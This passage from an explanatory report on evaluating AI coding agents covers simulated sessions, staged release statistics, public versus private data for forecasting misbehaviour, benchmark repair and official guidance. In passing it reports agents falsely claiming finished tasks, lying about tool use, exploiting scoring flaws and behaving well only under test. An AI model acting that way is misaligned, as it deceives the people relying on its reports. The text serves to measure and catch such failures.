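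The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and online services that it could read but not change. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

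This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated responses, so it may fail to detect its own mistakes. Sessions that look realistic can also give a wrong estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. The accuracy figures for the four releases come from ChatGPT and exclude Codex, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would forecast a coding agent's behaviour inside a company.

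### Releasing in stages and watching the results

Staged release tests a system under conditions that no advance test can reproduce. The developer or customer starts with a few users or low-risk tasks, measures what happens, and widens access only if the results meet a standard set beforehand.

Suppose the software company lets its agent merge 20 small, reversible changes a day, and engineers inspect each one afterwards. If they find no serious fault in 300 merges, which takes 15 working days, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of serious faults is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 merges without one, or 150 working days. The trial would need to be longer if faults took weeks to surface.

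The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. A clean trial on small changes is weak evidence about large ones, and the company has to start counting again if the vendor replaces the model. The company should also decide in advance what will stop the trial. Otherwise it may explain away each fault and continue until it gets a clean run, which is another form of unreported retry.

Monitoring has to continue after full release because a rate of misbehaviour measured in the first week may not hold in the tenth. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the standing instructions and other settings during deployment.

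### Realistic data and independent evaluators

Developers have the best data for this kind of test because users' conversations are private. But a developer that chooses the data, grades the replies and publishes the forecast is checking its own work. OpenAI's sample also came from users who let it use their conversations to improve its models, so some of those conversations may have influenced the training of the model under test.

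*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) investigates how much accuracy outsiders lose without private data. The researchers replaced OpenAI's conversations with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

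For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of less than three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but often not accurate enough to decide whether a failure is too frequent. In the main paper, predictions based on recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat.

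Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in predicting misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but it worsened predictions of concealed uncertainty much more.

WildChat was least accurate where the software company most needs help. Six categories cover agents' work, including falsely claiming to have finished a task and lying about tool use. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and outsiders can't correct for tasks that are missing from it. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of longer sessions with tools, which developers would check against their private data.

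An outsider could also write the grading instructions and have the developer apply them to private conversations. The outsider would then control what counts as a failure but would still have to trust the developer's sample. A hospital or software company could also use AITE's route for data owners to give NIST realistic data that no developer has seen, and NIST could test several models on that data. Such tests would be both independent and realistic, but this works only for tasks that the owner can package as a test, and NIST will accept few such tasks in the early phases.

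### Repairing a benchmark and retiring it

Even a benchmark that starts out sound needs maintenance. The 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated checks and attempts to exploit their scoring before release. Buchanan and colleagues later found that 28 tasks needed repair, some of them for more than one reason:

- In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the scoring disagreed. One task required an agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte but did not mention this.
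- In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29%, the task allowed too little memory, time or other resources.

The researchers had AI agents collect complaints and past transcripts, propose a diagnosis and draft a repair. A program then checked that the reference solution still passed, and a human maintainer decided whether to accept the change. The agents were useful for finding tasks that might need repair but unreliable at judging which ones did. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks. The agents missed 29% of these, and only 57% of the tasks they flagged were among the 28.

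Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and their positions by up to three places, but the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.958). Someone comparing one agent's score on 2.0 with another's on 2.1 could therefore mistake the effect of the repairs for a better agent. Maintainers can prevent this by numbering each version and rerunning some older agents on it. This takes computing time as well as reviewers' work.

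Time limits also affected the comparison of harnesses. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Most of the gap disappeared when both had 32 times as long. The difference would matter to a company whose engineers wait for the answer, but might not to one that can leave an agent running overnight.

These repairs make the tasks fairer, but agents' developers can still train on them, so the maintainers eventually have to replace the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting rules, when designing a benchmark, for revising or retiring it once its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another. A retired benchmark can still help to catch bad systems.

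### What official texts ask for

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter covers tests for systemic risks. Signatories commit to testing the model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with an equivalent harness and tools. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as their own staff. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluators.

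Under the Code, evaluations should be both realistic and independent. But an outside evaluator can match the expected use only if the developer discloses that use and provides the same tools. Because of the exceptions, a buyer also cannot assume that an outsider has tested every new model.

In the United States, NIST's main text on benchmarks is AI 800-2, which is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft, released in January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

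NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, leaves agents out of its guide to good practice and refers readers to the draft of AI 800-2, among other texts. It is unclear whether NIST has finished that draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a separate draft from November, is numbered SP 2400-801, so the final version of AI 800-2 might also have a new number. Until NIST confirms a final version, a vendor that claims to follow AI 800-2 should say which version it means.

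### What the software company should ask for

The company wants to know whether its agent can merge changes without review. It can ask the vendor for some of the evidence and has to collect the rest itself.

| Evidence | What a good result would rule out |
|---|---|
| The score on 100 of the company's own bug reports, filed after the model's last update, with later versions of the code removed | A score that depends on memorised or copied fixes, or on skills that do not carry over to the company's code |
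| The number of versions and runs the vendor tried, with every score | A published score that is high mainly because the vendor picked the luckiest attempt |
| Transcripts of passing runs, and results on a few impossible tasks | Frequent passes through flaws in the scoring |
| Engineers' review of 100 changes that passed the automated tests | Serious hidden faults in more than about 3% of passing changes, if the review finds none |
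| The exact model version, harness, settings, time limit and safeguards tested, with notice of any change | A score that belongs to a different configuration |
| Five attempts at each of a sample of tasks | An agent that often succeeds once and then fails at the same job |
| The rate at which the agent ignores warnings in real sessions | Good conduct that appears only in tests |
| The share of the agent's known faults that the company's checks miss | A checker that overlooks the same mistakes as the agent |
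| A trial of 300 reversible merges, inspected afterwards, with a stopping rule set beforehand | A serious-fault rate above 1% for that kind of change, if there are none |

The company would do best to start with the test on its own bug reports. The vendor could not have trained on those reports or used them to pick a version, so the company doesn't need the vendor's assurances on either point. But if the company tries ten agents that would each solve 80% in the long run and keeps the one that scores highest, that agent's score will be about 3 to 6 points too high on average, depending on how closely the agents' errors are related.

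If the agent still scores about 80%, the company should not let it merge everything unreviewed, whatever the rest of the evidence shows, because four faulty changes a day are too many. The remaining evidence is worth collecting only if it could justify a narrower permission.

Suppose the agent fails on many kinds of bug but gets all 20 routine package updates right. Twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the company picked out this group because the agent did well on it. The company should therefore run the 300-merge trial on new package updates and keep reviewing everything else. If the trial finds no failures, the company can stop reviewing those updates one by one, provided it still inspects a random sample and resumes full review whenever the vendor changes the agent.
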